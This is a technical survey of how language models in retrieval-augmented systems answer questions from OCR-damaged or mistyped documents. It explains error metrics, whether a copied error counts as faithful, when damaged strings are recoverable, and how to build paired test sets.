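# Grounding failures in language models that read noisy documents

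## How a reader model answers from a document, and how documents get damaged

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which piece is likely to come next and adding one. People use these models to answer questions about particular documents, such as contracts, scanned newspapers, or technical manuals. These documents often contain errors because someone mistyped them or because optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns images of pages into text, misread them.

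Suppose a page reads "The harbour was surveyed in 1874 by Captain Elias Thornbury." and the OCR output reads "The harbour was surveyed in 1874 by Captain E1ias Thombury." The digit 1 has replaced the letter l, and the letters r and n have merged into an m. A user then asks who surveyed the harbour. If the model names some other captain, such as Robert Marsh, the failure is ignored evidence, because the model has not used text that a person could still read. If it answers "E1ias Thombury", the failure is copied corruption, because the answer repeats the OCR errors. These are two of six possible outcomes. "E1ias" is easier to repair than "Thombury" because it can hardly be anything but Elias, while Thombury might be a real surname.

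Copying of this sort happens with real documents. *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025), a collection of questions about old texts in English, French and German, gives an example in which OCR had turned the title "Bürgermeister" (mayor) into "Bürgermeistet". A model asked who read out a certain report answered "Hrn. Bürgermeistet Mousson". The same passage also misspelled the name of the delegation whose report it was, but the model spelled that name correctly, probably because the question had contained the correct spelling.

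### Retriever and reader

The reader model is the language model that receives a question and one or more documents and writes the answer. When a user uploads a single file, the reader model can work alone. When the answer could be anywhere in a large collection, a search component called a retriever first picks the documents to give the reader model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave this combination of retriever and reader model its name, usually shortened to RAG. Combining the two can be very simple. For example, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) ran an existing search system over Wikipedia and added the text it found to the question.

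Many retrievers compare meanings rather than words. They convert the question q and each document d into vectors (lists of numbers) and score the pair by the dot product, Enc(d) · Enc(q) (Cho, Jeong and colleagues, 2024, *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back*). The highest-scoring documents go to the reader. Other retrievers, such as the widely used BM25, count how often the question's words occur in each document. A word-matching search for "Thornbury" will not match that name on a page that contains only "Thombury". Piryani and colleagues cite an earlier finding that misread text caused searches to miss 7% of the relevant documents.

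A wrong answer from a RAG system can therefore come from either the retriever or the reader, so an evaluation of the reader has to confirm that it received the right page. Readers often give wrong answers even when they have the right page. In the main test of *Found but Not Read* (2026), whose readers take images of pages, the retriever supplied every necessary page for 2,344 of 2,346 questions, so nearly all the errors were reading errors. Adding crops of the relevant blocks to the same input raised scores by 0.12 to 0.15, although the crops showed nothing that was not already on the pages. The readers had trouble finding the relevant passage among 16 dense pages, which can happen even when no letters are misread.

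### The document and the model's memory

During training, a language model stores a great deal of information in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers call this store parametric memory and the retrieved text non-parametric memory. The original RAG paper gave practical reasons for adding non-parametric memory: people can inspect it and replace it when the world changes, neither of which is easy with information stored in parameters.

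Cho and colleagues write the reader model's answer as a = LLM(d, q; θ), where d is the document, q the question and θ the model's parameters. The model produces the answer piece by piece, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each conditional on the document, the question and the pieces already written. Each of these probabilities depends on both d and θ, so the finished answer doesn't show whether it came from the document or the parameters.

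A memory answer is one that the model gives from training rather than from the document. It may well be correct. If Thornbury were a famous surveyor, a model could give his name, correctly spelled, even if the page were too garbled to contain any trace of it. An evaluator who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the model had read the damaged page. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by excluding questions from its test that language models could answer without the evidence. Memory can also conflict with the document. Damage weakens the document's influence on the answer but leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a model that would have followed a clean page may answer from memory when the page is damaged.

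### Why one wrong letter can change so much

Most language models process text as tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary, rather than letter by letter. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The model then looks up a vector for each number and computes with the vectors. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 tokenizers with vocabularies ranging from 259 to more than 256,000 entries.

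Which tokens get into a vocabulary depends largely on how frequent they are. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts from small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. As a result, common words end up as single tokens while rarer ones remain in pieces. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted the method from data compression so that translation models could handle words outside a fixed word list.

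A typo turns a common word into a rare string. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "doctor" mistyped as "doctro". The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while that of Meta's Llama 3.2 splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". The two spellings look nearly identical to a person, but the model receives different numbers and looks up different vectors, and the vectors of the pieces need not resemble the vector of the whole word. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared "import" with its parts "im" and "port" and found a cosine similarity of 0.13, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A tokenizer that works on single bytes avoids the problem, since "doctro" is then the same six bytes as "doctor" with two of them swapped, but it splits every text into many more tokens.

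Language models can reassemble words that have been split into pieces. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed three models ordinary text cut into single characters and looked for the original tokens in the models' internal states. Depending on the model and the test, between 51% and 97% of the tokens were recoverable at the best layer. Removing the recovered words from the early layers made the models' answers worse, which is good evidence that the models were using them. But every letter in that text was correct. If a document has "Thombury" where it should have "Thornbury", a model that reassembles the pieces correctly still gets "Thombury", and it needs some other reason to consider "Thornbury".

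### Where the damage comes from

Noise here means damage to a document's characters or layout. The most familiar source is human typing, where people hit a neighbouring key, drop a letter or swap two. Cho and colleagues point out that even Wikipedia, which many RAG experiments search, frequently contains small mistakes.

OCR often confuses characters that look alike. Besides producing rn for m and l for 1, it reads a capital O as a zero and the long s in old German print as an f or an l. Piryani and colleagues list faded ink, irregular fonts and physical damage among the causes of OCR errors. OCR also drops or misplaces spaces. In the passage about the mayor, "und von" had become "undvon" and "des Standes" "desStandes". Such an error can alter the tokens on both sides of the space, even though it changes no letters.

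Some of the worst damage leaves every character correct. If a table pairs 1874 with Thornbury in one row and 1881 with Marsh in the next, software that reads down the columns and discards the grid may give the reader model "1874 1881 Thornbury Marsh", which no longer shows which year belongs to which man. Similar damage occurs when software reads straight across a page with several columns. Zhang and colleagues distinguish errors of content, which they call semantic noise, from formatting noise, such as stray bold markers or a table written in one markup language rather than another. Formatting noise leaves the meaning intact but can still disrupt a retriever or reader model.

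Speech transcripts contain a different kind of error, because speech recognition software chooses among words that sound alike. It might write "Elias Thornberry" in place of a similar-sounding name. Because "Elias Thornberry" is a plausible name, neither a spelling checker nor a careful reader would notice the mistake from the text alone.

Better OCR has not solved the problem. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran ten recent OCR systems on 570 industrial documents. The best system, PaddleOCR-VL, scored 92.9 on an established benchmark but 78.2 on the new set. Another, HunyuanOCR, scored 86.1 on the new set's plain text but 52.5 on its tables. The documents came from eleven deliberately difficult categories, including very long receipts and tables that run across pages, so scores on the new set describe hard cases rather than the average office file.

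Much of the literature on RAG uses "noise" to mean irrelevant or false documents rather than damaged ones. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025), for instance, trains a text-shortening model on retrieved documents that include factual errors, and does not deal with misread letters. Cho and colleagues distinguish low-level errors (typos and faulty preprocessing) from high-level errors (irrelevant or counterfactual content). The two call for opposite behaviour. A reader model should set aside a page about the wrong harbour, but setting aside the page with "E1ias Thombury" on it is the failure under study. A model that has learned to discount odd-looking input might do well against irrelevant documents and badly against damaged ones.

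### Measuring the damage

The usual measures are the character error rate (CER) and the word error rate (WER). Both rest on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns the damaged text back into the clean text:

CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of characters in the clean text

WER applies the same formula to whole words. The clean Thornbury sentence has 10 words and 60 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. Restoring it from the damaged version takes three character edits: change 1 to l, change m to r, and insert n. CER is therefore 3/60, or 5%. Two words are wrong, so WER is 2/10, or 20%. These are ordinary figures for digitised print. The French texts of Piryani and colleagues average a CER of 5.2% and a WER of 19.0%, and their English texts average 9.9% and 25.9%.

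The sentence has a CER of only 5%, but both words of the answer are damaged. Over "Elias Thornbury" alone, the CER is 20% and the WER is 100%. Other versions of the sentence show that where the errors fall matters more than how many there are.

| Damaged part of the sentence | Character edits | CER | WER | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "E1ias Thombury" | 3 | 5.0% | 20% | Both words damaged |
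| "Tbe harb0ur was surveved" | 3 | 5.0% | 30% | None; the name is intact |
| "Elias Thorn bury" | 1 | 1.7% | 20% | Surname split in two |
| "Elias Thornberry" | 2 | 3.3% | 10% | A different, plausible surname |
| "in 1814" | 1 | 1.7% | 10% | Name intact; the year is wrong and looks right |

The version with "Tbe harb0ur" has the highest WER of the five, but its errors don't affect the answer to the question of who surveyed the harbour.

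Long answers are more likely to be damaged than the average error rate suggests. If errors fell independently on 5% of letters, a nine-letter surname would survive intact 63% of the time (0.95 to the ninth power), and the fourteen letters of "Elias Thornbury" only about 49% of the time. Real errors cluster, since a stain or a worn piece of type spoils several neighbouring letters at once, so the share of damaged names at a given CER will usually be lower than this calculation implies, though it can still be far above 5%.

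Neither rate measures the loss of meaning conveyed by formatting. Sun and colleagues describe a contract in which "ninety (90)" days had been struck out and replaced with "sixty (60)". The OCR software transcribed every character correctly but dropped the strikethrough, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and the language model attributed the confusing wording to drafting errors. Across documents where bold, colour or crossing-out carries meaning, OCR accuracy averaged 82.9% and final answer accuracy about 53%. On watermarked pages, OCR accuracy was slightly lower, at 80.5%, but 90.2% of the answers were correct. With the strongest OCR system, switching from clean text to OCR output on the visually marked documents reduced the share of evidence retrieved by 10.6 points and answer accuracy by 41.2 points, so most of the loss arose after retrieval, when the reader model already had the text.

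## Deciding what counts as a grounded answer when the source is damaged

An evaluator needs to know the right answer. This is rarely hard when the page is clean. But when the page reads "Captain E1ias Thombury", people who build tests disagree about whether a faithful model should give the name as it appears in the text or the name the writer meant.

### Correct, grounded and verbatim

An answer is correct if it matches the true or intended value, wherever the model got it. It is grounded if the model drew it from the supplied document and it matches what the document states. It is verbatim if it reproduces the document's characters exactly. On a clean page without factual mistakes, a model that reads properly gives answers with all three properties, so tests on clean text seldom need to separate them.

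An answer can be correct, grounded or verbatim without being either of the other two. If a model answers "Elias Thornbury" from memory, the answer is correct but not grounded, and it is not verbatim because the page has "E1ias Thombury". If the page's writer got the date wrong and put "eighteen hundred and forty-seven", a model that answers "1847" gives a grounded answer, although the date is false and those digits appear nowhere on the page. If the next sentence on the page is "Captain Robert Marsh surveyed it again in 1881", a model that names Robert Marsh as the surveyor of 1874 has copied a legible string exactly, but the answer is wrong and the document does not support it.

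A correct answer recalled from memory looks the same as one read from the document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem with citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany may cite a document that states this, and the citation is correct whether or not the model used the document. If the model produced the answer from memory and then looked for a document that agreed, they call the citation post-rationalized. They count a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. Some earlier work used "faithfulness" to mean support alone, so a published faithfulness score may measure only whether the document supports the answer.

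To see how common post-rationalization is, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model trained for RAG, and added them to other documents without any supporting context. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, and in 57% when the model had previously marked it as relevant but not cited it. The evidence is indirect, because the test assumes that the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and it covers only one model. But it gives good reason not to treat a document's support for an answer as proof that the model read the document.

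Damage to the source makes the causal condition harder to apply. According to Wallat and colleagues, changing the relevant information in a faithfully cited document should change either the answer or how the model reaches it. An OCR error is one such change. If the page now reads "E1ias Thombury" and the model still answers "Elias Thornbury", it may have repaired the name or may never have used the page.

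Repairing damaged text also depends on training, since nothing on the page shows that Elias is a name or that OCR software confuses rn with m. A workable rule is to treat general knowledge of spelling, names and scanning errors as part of reading, and knowledge of this survey as memory. If the page had read "Captain 5arah Whit1ock", a model that reads the page would answer "Sarah Whitlock", while one that relies on memory would still answer "Elias Thornbury".

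### Six outcomes for a damaged answer

Suppose a user asks who surveyed the harbour in 1874, and the page contains the damaged sentence followed by the legible one about Marsh. The model will usually respond in one of the following ways.

| Outcome | Example | Correct? | Grounded? | Verbatim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended value recovered from the document | "Elias Thornbury", worked out from the damaged letters | Yes | Yes, unless only the literal text counts | No |
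| Corrupted string copied | "E1ias Thombury" | No | Only if the literal text counts | Yes |
| Memory answer | "Elias Thornbury", recalled from training | Sometimes | No | Usually not |
| Another string taken from the document | "Robert Marsh" | No | No | Yes |
| Plausible but wrong correction | "Elias Thompson" | No | No | No |
| Refusal or flag | "The surveyor's name is not clearly legible." | Gives no value | Yes, if the text really is unclear | No |

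The wording of an answer does not always show which outcome occurred. "Elias Thompson" might be a bad repair of "Thombury" or come from the model's partial recall of somebody in its training data.

Copied corruption is the second row of the table. A response counts as ignored evidence if the right words were still legible but the model gave an answer from memory that differs from the document, took a string from elsewhere on the page, or refused to answer. Recovered values and wrong corrections are both silent corrections if the model doesn't mention the change. The user then can't tell whether the change was right.

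A model can also attach a flag to a value, as in "Elias Thornbury (the text reads 'E1ias Thombury')". The evaluator should therefore record the value and the flag separately. In *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) similarly use separate scores to test Greek question answering. They compare each answer with a reference answer, check whether it is faithful to the retrieved passages, check its citations against the known source passage, and score refusals on questions whose source passage they have removed.

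A refusal should also explain why the model has no answer. If the page names a surveyor but the name is illegible, the model should say that the name is illegible. A user who is wrongly told that the page does not name a surveyor has no reason to check the original scan.

Existing lists of RAG errors cover only some of these outcomes. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues distinguish sixteen types in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025). Their "parametric overreliance" is close to a memory answer, and their "misinterpretation" includes answers built from the wrong part of a document. In one example, a user asks what sentences two defendants received, and the model gives the first defendant's sentence correctly but reports the second defendant's right to appeal instead of his five-year term. Their "abstention failure" is an answer given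 when the model should have declined. None of the types covers copied corruption, because Leung and colleagues deliberately exclude faults in the documents themselves.

### Is a copied error faithful?

On the literal view, "E1ias Thombury" is the faithful answer, because those are the characters in the document. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, a study of vision-language models, which read images of pages. They inserted errors into ordinary text, turned it into page images, and used the altered text as the reference. By their standard, a model that reads "prbolem" and outputs "problem" has rewritten the document. They accept that rewriting can repair genuine errors, but note that legal documents, medical records and historical manuscripts may need a literal transcription.

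The literal view has practical advantages. The reference is exact, so evaluators will always agree on it and don't have to guess what a writer meant. Users can also tell from an odd string like "E1ias" that something went wrong, which a smooth correction would hide.

The opposing view is that a document's content is what its author wrote, and the harbour page's author never mentioned anyone called Thombury. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) supports this view. It defines a statement s as attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the sentence "According to P, s". A hearer who knows how OCR fails would hesitate over "According to the page, Captain Thombury surveyed the harbour." Annotators are also asked to imagine that they wrote the source and to consider whether they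 would accept the answer as an accurate representation of it. The harbour page's author would accept "Elias Thornbury" and object to "E1ias Thombury".

Rashkin and colleagues also tell annotators to ignore whether the source is true. Together, the two instructions separate an author's mistake from later damage. If the author wrote 1847 where 1874 was right, the grounded answer is 1847. If the author wrote 1874 and OCR software turned it into 1814, the author's statement was 1874. But the reader model receives only the final text, which often doesn't show which of these happened.

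This definition does not clearly support the author's side, because annotators have to apply it strictly, without further assumptions. In one worked example, the answer "late 1904" fails because the source has only "1904". In another case, three of five annotators ruled that a source containing only "she" and "veneman" did not support an answer naming Ann Veneman. Annotators this strict might well reject "Thornbury" if the source had "Thombury". The question does not arise for badly damaged text, because annotators are told to flag malformed items, which are then left out of the scores. The formal definition allows for an answer that nobody can interpret, but not for a source with the same problem.

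FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of answers to requests about long documents, leaves the same gap. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines an accurate response as one in which every claim is supported by the prompt or needs no support. The model must not use outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. Jacovi and colleagues removed PDF documents that OCR had made unreadable and avoided requests that required interpreting an author's intent, so the benchmark offers little guidance on repairing damaged text. One of their instructions for the models that judge the answers permits world knowledge only if it is "truly trivial". Reading "E1ias" as Elias probably qualifies, but reading "Thombury" as Thornbury is harder to classify. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Tao, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's second version, which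 keeps the same requests and definition and changes only the judge models and their instructions.

Part of the disagreement is about which document the answer should be faithful to. The page images that Lee and colleagues made contain "prbolem", printed legibly, so correcting it departs from the page. In the harbour case, the paper page contains "Thornbury" and only the OCR output contains "Thombury", so copying the OCR output departs from the page. For letters hidden by a blot or blur, Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 test by He and others in which the reference answer omits unreadable characters and guessing them counts as an error. That rule suits a model that receives the image. A model that receives only OCR text can't tell which letters were unclear, because the software has already replaced each unclear mark with a definite letter.

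The author's view is better when the user asks who did the harbour survey, because nobody named E1ias Thombury did it. If the user asks for a copy of the sentence, the literal view is better because the request is about the text itself. But the author's view helps only when the model can work out what the author wrote.

### When a damaged string is recoverable

Recovering a damaged string means choosing among the values that could have produced it. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each candidate:

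P(v | x, c) ∝ P(x | v) × P(v | c)

Here x is the string in the document, v is a candidate for the original value, and c is the surrounding context. The first factor on the right is the probability that v would appear as x, and the second is the probability of v from the context alone. A string is recoverable when one candidate is far more probable than the rest, given both x and c.

"E1ias" has one plausible reading and "Thombury" has two, Thornbury and Thombury itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misreads rn as m 2% of the time and that the surname Thornbury is a thousand times as common as Thombury. The odds in favor of Thornbury are about 0.02 × 1,000 to 1, or 20 to 1, which makes it about 95% likely. A legible "Thornbury" elsewhere on the page would make that reading nearly certain.

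A damaged name can usually be recovered because most strings of letters are not names. Of the roughly 5.4 trillion possible nine-letter strings, only a tiny share are surnames, so an error in a surname usually produces a string that looks wrong and is close to only one or two real names. Errors in numbers can't be caught or corrected this way, because every string of digits is a number.

In a scanned date that reads "1B74", the B is clearly an error, but it could stand for an 8 or a 3, which gives 1874 or 1374. If the software turns 8 into B four times as often as it turns 3 into B, and the context favours neither year, 1874 is 80% likely, and a model that always chooses it will be wrong one time in five. A mention of steamships on the page would rule out 1374. In a history of a port from the Middle Ages onwards, the sentence containing the date might fit either year.

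When a digit is misread as another digit, as in "1814" for 1874, the damage is invisible. The same can happen with a dose. If "5.0 mg" loses its decimal point, it becomes "50 mg", ten times as much, and for some drugs both are real doses. The letter O in "5O mg" shows that the text is damaged, but not whether a decimal point is missing too.

There are exceptions on both sides. Some numbers can be checked against other information in the document. A contract may give "ninety (90)" days in words and digits, and a column of figures may have a total. A weekday can help check a date, since 5 May 1874 was a Tuesday and 5 May 1814 was a Thursday. Some names, though, are easy to confuse with others that are just as plausible. Marsh and March are both surnames, and many drug names differ by only a few letters.

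The clue may also come from the question, as it probably did when the model in the mayor example spelled the delegation's name correctly. Jacovi and colleagues count the user's request as part of the prompt that can support a claim, so a spelling taken from the question would pass under their definition. But a user who misremembers the captain's name and asks about "Thornberry's survey" may get the same mistake back, apparently confirmed by the document.

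### A policy for each use

Whether a model should repair a string without comment depends on how likely the repair is to be right and on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that the repair is right, W the cost of a wrong value that the user doesn't notice, and F the cost of sending the user to check the original. Silent repair costs less on average than sending the user to check only if

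(1 − p) × W < F, or equivalently p > 1 − F/W

If checking takes a minute and correcting a wrong surname takes an hour, p has to exceed 59/60, or about 98.3%. The 95% for "Thombury" is below that. If a wrong dose does harm equivalent to 10,000 minutes of checking, the threshold rises to 99.99%. A repair with a flag is often better than either choice, because it gives the user the likely value and a warning in only a few extra words.

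| Use | "E1ias Thombury" | "1B74" |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Copy it as it stands | Copy it as it stands |
| Question answering | Answer "Elias Thornbury" and quote the damaged text | Answer "probably 1874" and quote the damaged text if the context supports it; otherwise give both years |
| High-stakes values | Quote the damaged text and ask the user to check the original | Quote the damaged text and ask the user to check the original; do not pick a year |

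Transcription keeps the error because people use transcripts as evidence of what a text contains. A lawyer may need to know that a contract has a misprint, and a historian may be studying the spelling. Suggested corrections can go in a separate note, where a reader can reject them. Cleaning up OCR output has a different purpose, which is to restore the text of the paper page, so "Thombury" should become "Thornbury" but the printer's own misprints should stay.

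In ordinary question answering, the model should recover the value and flag the change. The flag matters most for strings such as "Thombury", where the correction is probably right but not certain. It adds little when the only change is "E1ias" to "Elias", and if a system flags every misread letter in a long scanned report, its users will learn to skip the flags.

For high-stakes values such as doses, payment amounts, legal deadlines and the identity of a patient or defendant, the policy should depend on the type of value rather than the model's confidence. The model has no measured error rates from which to calculate how likely its reading of a particular page is to be correct. Even strict flagging catches only visible damage. It would catch "5O mg", with a letter O in place of the zero, but miss an incorrect "50 mg", so a person still has to compare such values with the original image or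 a second record.

A test should tell the model which policy applies. Lee and colleagues wanted to see what the general-purpose models did by default, so they asked them to extract all the text and output only that text, with no instruction about odd spellings. A model that corrected "prbolem" therefore had not disobeyed an instruction to preserve it, and the required format left no room for a note about the spelling.

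The scoring rules must also match the policy. FACTS Grounding counts a response as inaccurate if it does not adequately address the user's request. Jacovi and colleagues introduced this rule to stop models from scoring well with safe, empty answers, and their examples are vague summaries of readable documents. Under the same rule, a model that declined to read a dose from a damaged page could lose the mark for doing what a pharmacist would want. A test of damaged documents should credit a refusal when the value is unrecoverable, but not when it is still legible.

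## Building a test set of damaged documents

Each item in a test set needs a question, a clean document and the answer that the document states. The evaluator makes a damaged copy of the document, asks the same question about both versions, and compares the answers. If the two prompts differ only in the damage, the damage explains any drop in the score too large to be chance.

### Making the pairs

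Each question must be answerable from the clean document, because otherwise a wrong answer on the damaged version may have nothing to do with the damage. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, built a benchmark called NoiserBench from existing question sets. They used a separate model to estimate how strongly each document supported its answer, and kept only items with an estimated probability of at least 0.8. For OHRBench, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question ten times from the relevant passage and dropped questions with fewer than three consistent and correct answers. This and their other filters left 8,498 of 15,317 candidates. Such filters also remove questions that are hard for the filtering model even on clean text, so the remaining questions are somewhat easier than those in real use.

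The evaluator then marks every place where the document states the answer. The harbour page might mention "Capt. Thornbury" again in a caption. If the damage misses that caption, a model can read the surname there, and the item no longer tests what it was meant to.

A program can now damage the copy and record its edits and the random seed that produced them. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for this step in *The Text Uncanny Valley*. They inserted spaces into words and asked language models to find lines that were missing from, or added to, a second version of a document. One seed chose the lines and another placed the spaces, so the models had to find the same lines at every level of damage. They also repeated the damage with three different seeds. Repetition matters in question answering too, because a single edit in an unlucky place can determine whether a model answers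 a question correctly.

Everything else stays the same, including the instructions, the model version, the question's spelling and the page's position among any other documents. Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, removes most of the random variation between runs.

Pairing also makes a small test more precise. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly from the clean pages and 140 from the damaged ones, a drop of 10 percentage points, with 26 answers changing from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The standard error of that drop is about 4.3 points if the evaluator treats the runs as two unrelated samples, but about 2.7 points if the evaluator uses the pairs, because only the 32 changed answers add uncertainty.

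### Damage inside and outside the answer

The most important decision is whether the damage may touch the answer span, the words that state the answer. If the span is intact and the model gives a different answer, it has ignored legible evidence rather than copied a corrupted answer. If the span is damaged, the model can copy the damaged text, repair it or replace it. A wrong answer is then hard to classify as ignored evidence, because the right one was no longer fully legible.

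| Version of the page | Text | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | "The harbour was surveyed in 1874 by Captain Elias Thornbury." | Whether the model can answer at all |
| Damage outside the answer | "Tbe harb0ur was surveved in 1874 by Captain Elias Thornbury." | Ignored evidence |
| Damage inside the answer | "The harbour was surveyed in 1874 by Captain E1ias Thombury." | Copied corruption and wrong corrections |
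| Damage in both places | "Tbe harb0ur was surveved in 1874 by Captain E1ias Thombury." | Whether damaged surroundings make repair harder |
| No document | None | Memory answers |
| Answer swapped, damage outside it | "Tbe harb0ur was surveved in 1874 by Captain Sarah Whitlock." | Whether the answer follows the document |

A test with only one kind of damage can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a model not to rely on any passage with odd spelling. The model will stop answering "E1ias Thombury", so its score will improve on a test that damages only the answers. But it may also skip the sentence containing "Tbe harb0ur", even though the captain's name there is clear. Only the version with damage outside the answer would reveal this failure.

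Damage placed at random over the whole page affects some answers and not others, so a single average score mixes two different tests in a proportion that depends on the length of the answer.

The evaluator should protect both the answer span and the facts that link it to the question, or at least keep those facts recoverable. If the user asks who surveyed the harbour in 1874 and the damaged page says "1814", the model has some reason to doubt that Thornbury is the right man. A program can then check each copy to confirm that the answer still appears exactly in the protected version and nowhere in the version with a damaged answer.

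Each damaged answer also needs a label for how recoverable it is. Items with an invisible error, such as "1814" for 1874, help estimate how often users would receive wrong values, but scoring them together with visible errors, such as "E1ias" for Elias, would understate how well a model handles the errors it can detect.

### The control conditions

The clean page shows how often the model fails for reasons other than damage. The control without a document shows how many questions the model can answer from its training, which can be a large share. In NoiserBench, Llama 3 8B picked the right option for 51.6% of questions with no document and 86.6% with a clean, correct one, though some of the 51.6% came from guessing among the four options. Making the page unreadable has little effect on questions the model can answer from its training, so these questions make the damage look less harmful than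 it is.

Evaluators can drop these questions or score them separately. Dropping them works best when the model under test does the filtering. Zhang and colleagues filtered theirs with GPT-4o, but another reader model may have memorized different facts.

For the swapped control, the evaluator replaces "Elias Thornbury" with "Sarah Whitlock" everywhere on the page, corrects any pronouns, and adds the same damage to the surrounding words. If the model then answers "Sarah Whitlock", the name must have come from the page. The replacement should be about as long and as easy to misread as the original, so that its damaged version is equally hard to repair.

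### Sources of noise

Random character edits are the easiest noise to make. A program such as textnoisr, the package Wu and colleagues used, substitutes, deletes, inserts or swaps characters at a chosen rate. The evaluator controls the exact number and location of the edits. But uniform random edits don't take into account which letters look alike. They may turn "Thornbury" into "Thoqnbury", which scanning would rarely produce and which is easier to recognise as an error than "Thombury", where "rn" has become "m". Random edits also don't cluster as real damage does.

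Moderate artificial noise can hurt a model's performance more than extreme noise. Tong and colleagues inserted spaces between letters, varying the share of gaps filled in eleven steps from none to all. Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst at moderate rates and partly recovered when every letter stood alone. Grok-4.1-Fast's performance mostly fell as the rate rose. When words could be split only after their first letter, the dip shrank considerably on contracts and mathematics problems, which suggests that irregular splitting caused much of it. A test with only clean and extremely damaged pages would have missed the worst results.

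Tong and colleagues describe moderate splitting as typical of OCR output, which seems too strong. The harbour sentence has 41 places where a space could split a word. Adding spaces at half of them, about 20, would give a CER of about 34%, well above the 9.9% average that Piryani and colleagues measured in their English texts. The models were also comparing two versions of a document line by line, which may depend more on exact matching than question answering does.

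Keyboard noise replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, producing errors such as "Thornbiry". Natural typos come from collections of mistakes that people have made, such as "recieve". Both are better than random edits for testing emails or web pages. However, collections of natural typos cover common words much better than surnames and numbers, which are the usual answers in these tests. Neither method reproduces the merged letters and scrambled columns of a scan, and neither does GARAG, the typo attack by Cho and colleagues, which works on plain text.

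Rendering a page as an image and running OCR on it produces more realistic errors. Zhang and colleagues first distorted their page images with effects such as paper texture, blur, shadows, creases and the lines left by dirty rollers. One annotator adjusted the effects until another, who did not know which pages had been altered, could no longer pick out the artificial ones. They made three sets of pages, with one weak distortion per page at the mild level, one strong distortion at the moderate level, and two chosen at random at the severe level. Running three OCR systems on each set produced nine damaged collections.

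The evaluator can't choose which words the OCR software misreads, so a program has to align the output with the clean text afterwards and sort the items by whether the answer was read correctly. The groups may differ in other ways, since damaged answers will often come from small print or crowded tables. A rendered page also lacks old typefaces, handwriting and decades of wear unless the original image had them.

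Archive scans with corrected transcriptions, such as those in MultiOCR-QA, contain real damage. But correcting them takes a lot of human work, and the evaluator can't control the type or position of the errors. The corrected text may also differ from the OCR text in more than spelling.

*From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) tested how well five small open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, extract fields from scanned forms and receipts. Each model received either the dataset's own transcription or the output of one of three OCR programs, with the same prompt and decoding settings. The model that ranked first on the clean transcriptions lost first place on the OCR text in 10 of 27 comparisons, one for each combination of three collections, three OCR programs and three measures. Choosing a model by its clean-text score would often have been a mistake. Misread letters may explain only part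 of the change, because the transcriptions of the forms followed the position of the words on the page, while the OCR text kept the software's order. One of the collections also had just 47 usable forms, few enough for close rankings to change by chance.

A practical compromise is to collect typical errors from real scans, such as "rn" becoming "m", and insert them where the test needs them. A smaller set of unaltered scans can then show whether the results hold for real documents.

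### Equal error rates and unequal damage

CER ignores both where an error falls and how hard it is to repair. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) compares an OCR system that misreads "strategically" as "strategicallv" with one that misreads the agency acronym "AGFD" as "ACFD". Each error is one edit, but any reader can repair the adverb, while the changed acronym looks like the name of another organisation.

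Their alternative, semCER, keeps the alignment and the denominator of CER but gives each edit a severity between 0 and 1:

semCER = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_q) / m

Here q is the number of edits, m is the number of characters in the clean text, and s is the severity of an edit. If every severity is 1, the result is ordinary CER. A language model judges each edit in its line on a scale from level 0, a cosmetic change, to level 4, a false reading that looks perfectly normal. Between these are obvious errors that context repairs (level 1), valid alternatives that a reader may notice (level 2), and errors that a reader can detect but not repair (level 3). The severity is the average level, weighted by the probability p_k that the judge gives to each level k, and divided by 4:

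s = (0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄) / 4

The harbour sentence shows how weighting edits by severity can reverse a ranking. "Tbe harb0ur was surveved" contains three edits, all obvious and correctable from context. If each has a severity of 0.25, semCER is 0.75/60, or 1.25%. Changing 1874 to 1814 takes one edit, but the result looks normal, so its severity is close to 1 and semCER is about 1.7%. CER ranks them the other way round, at 5% for the three misspellings and 1.7% for the changed date.

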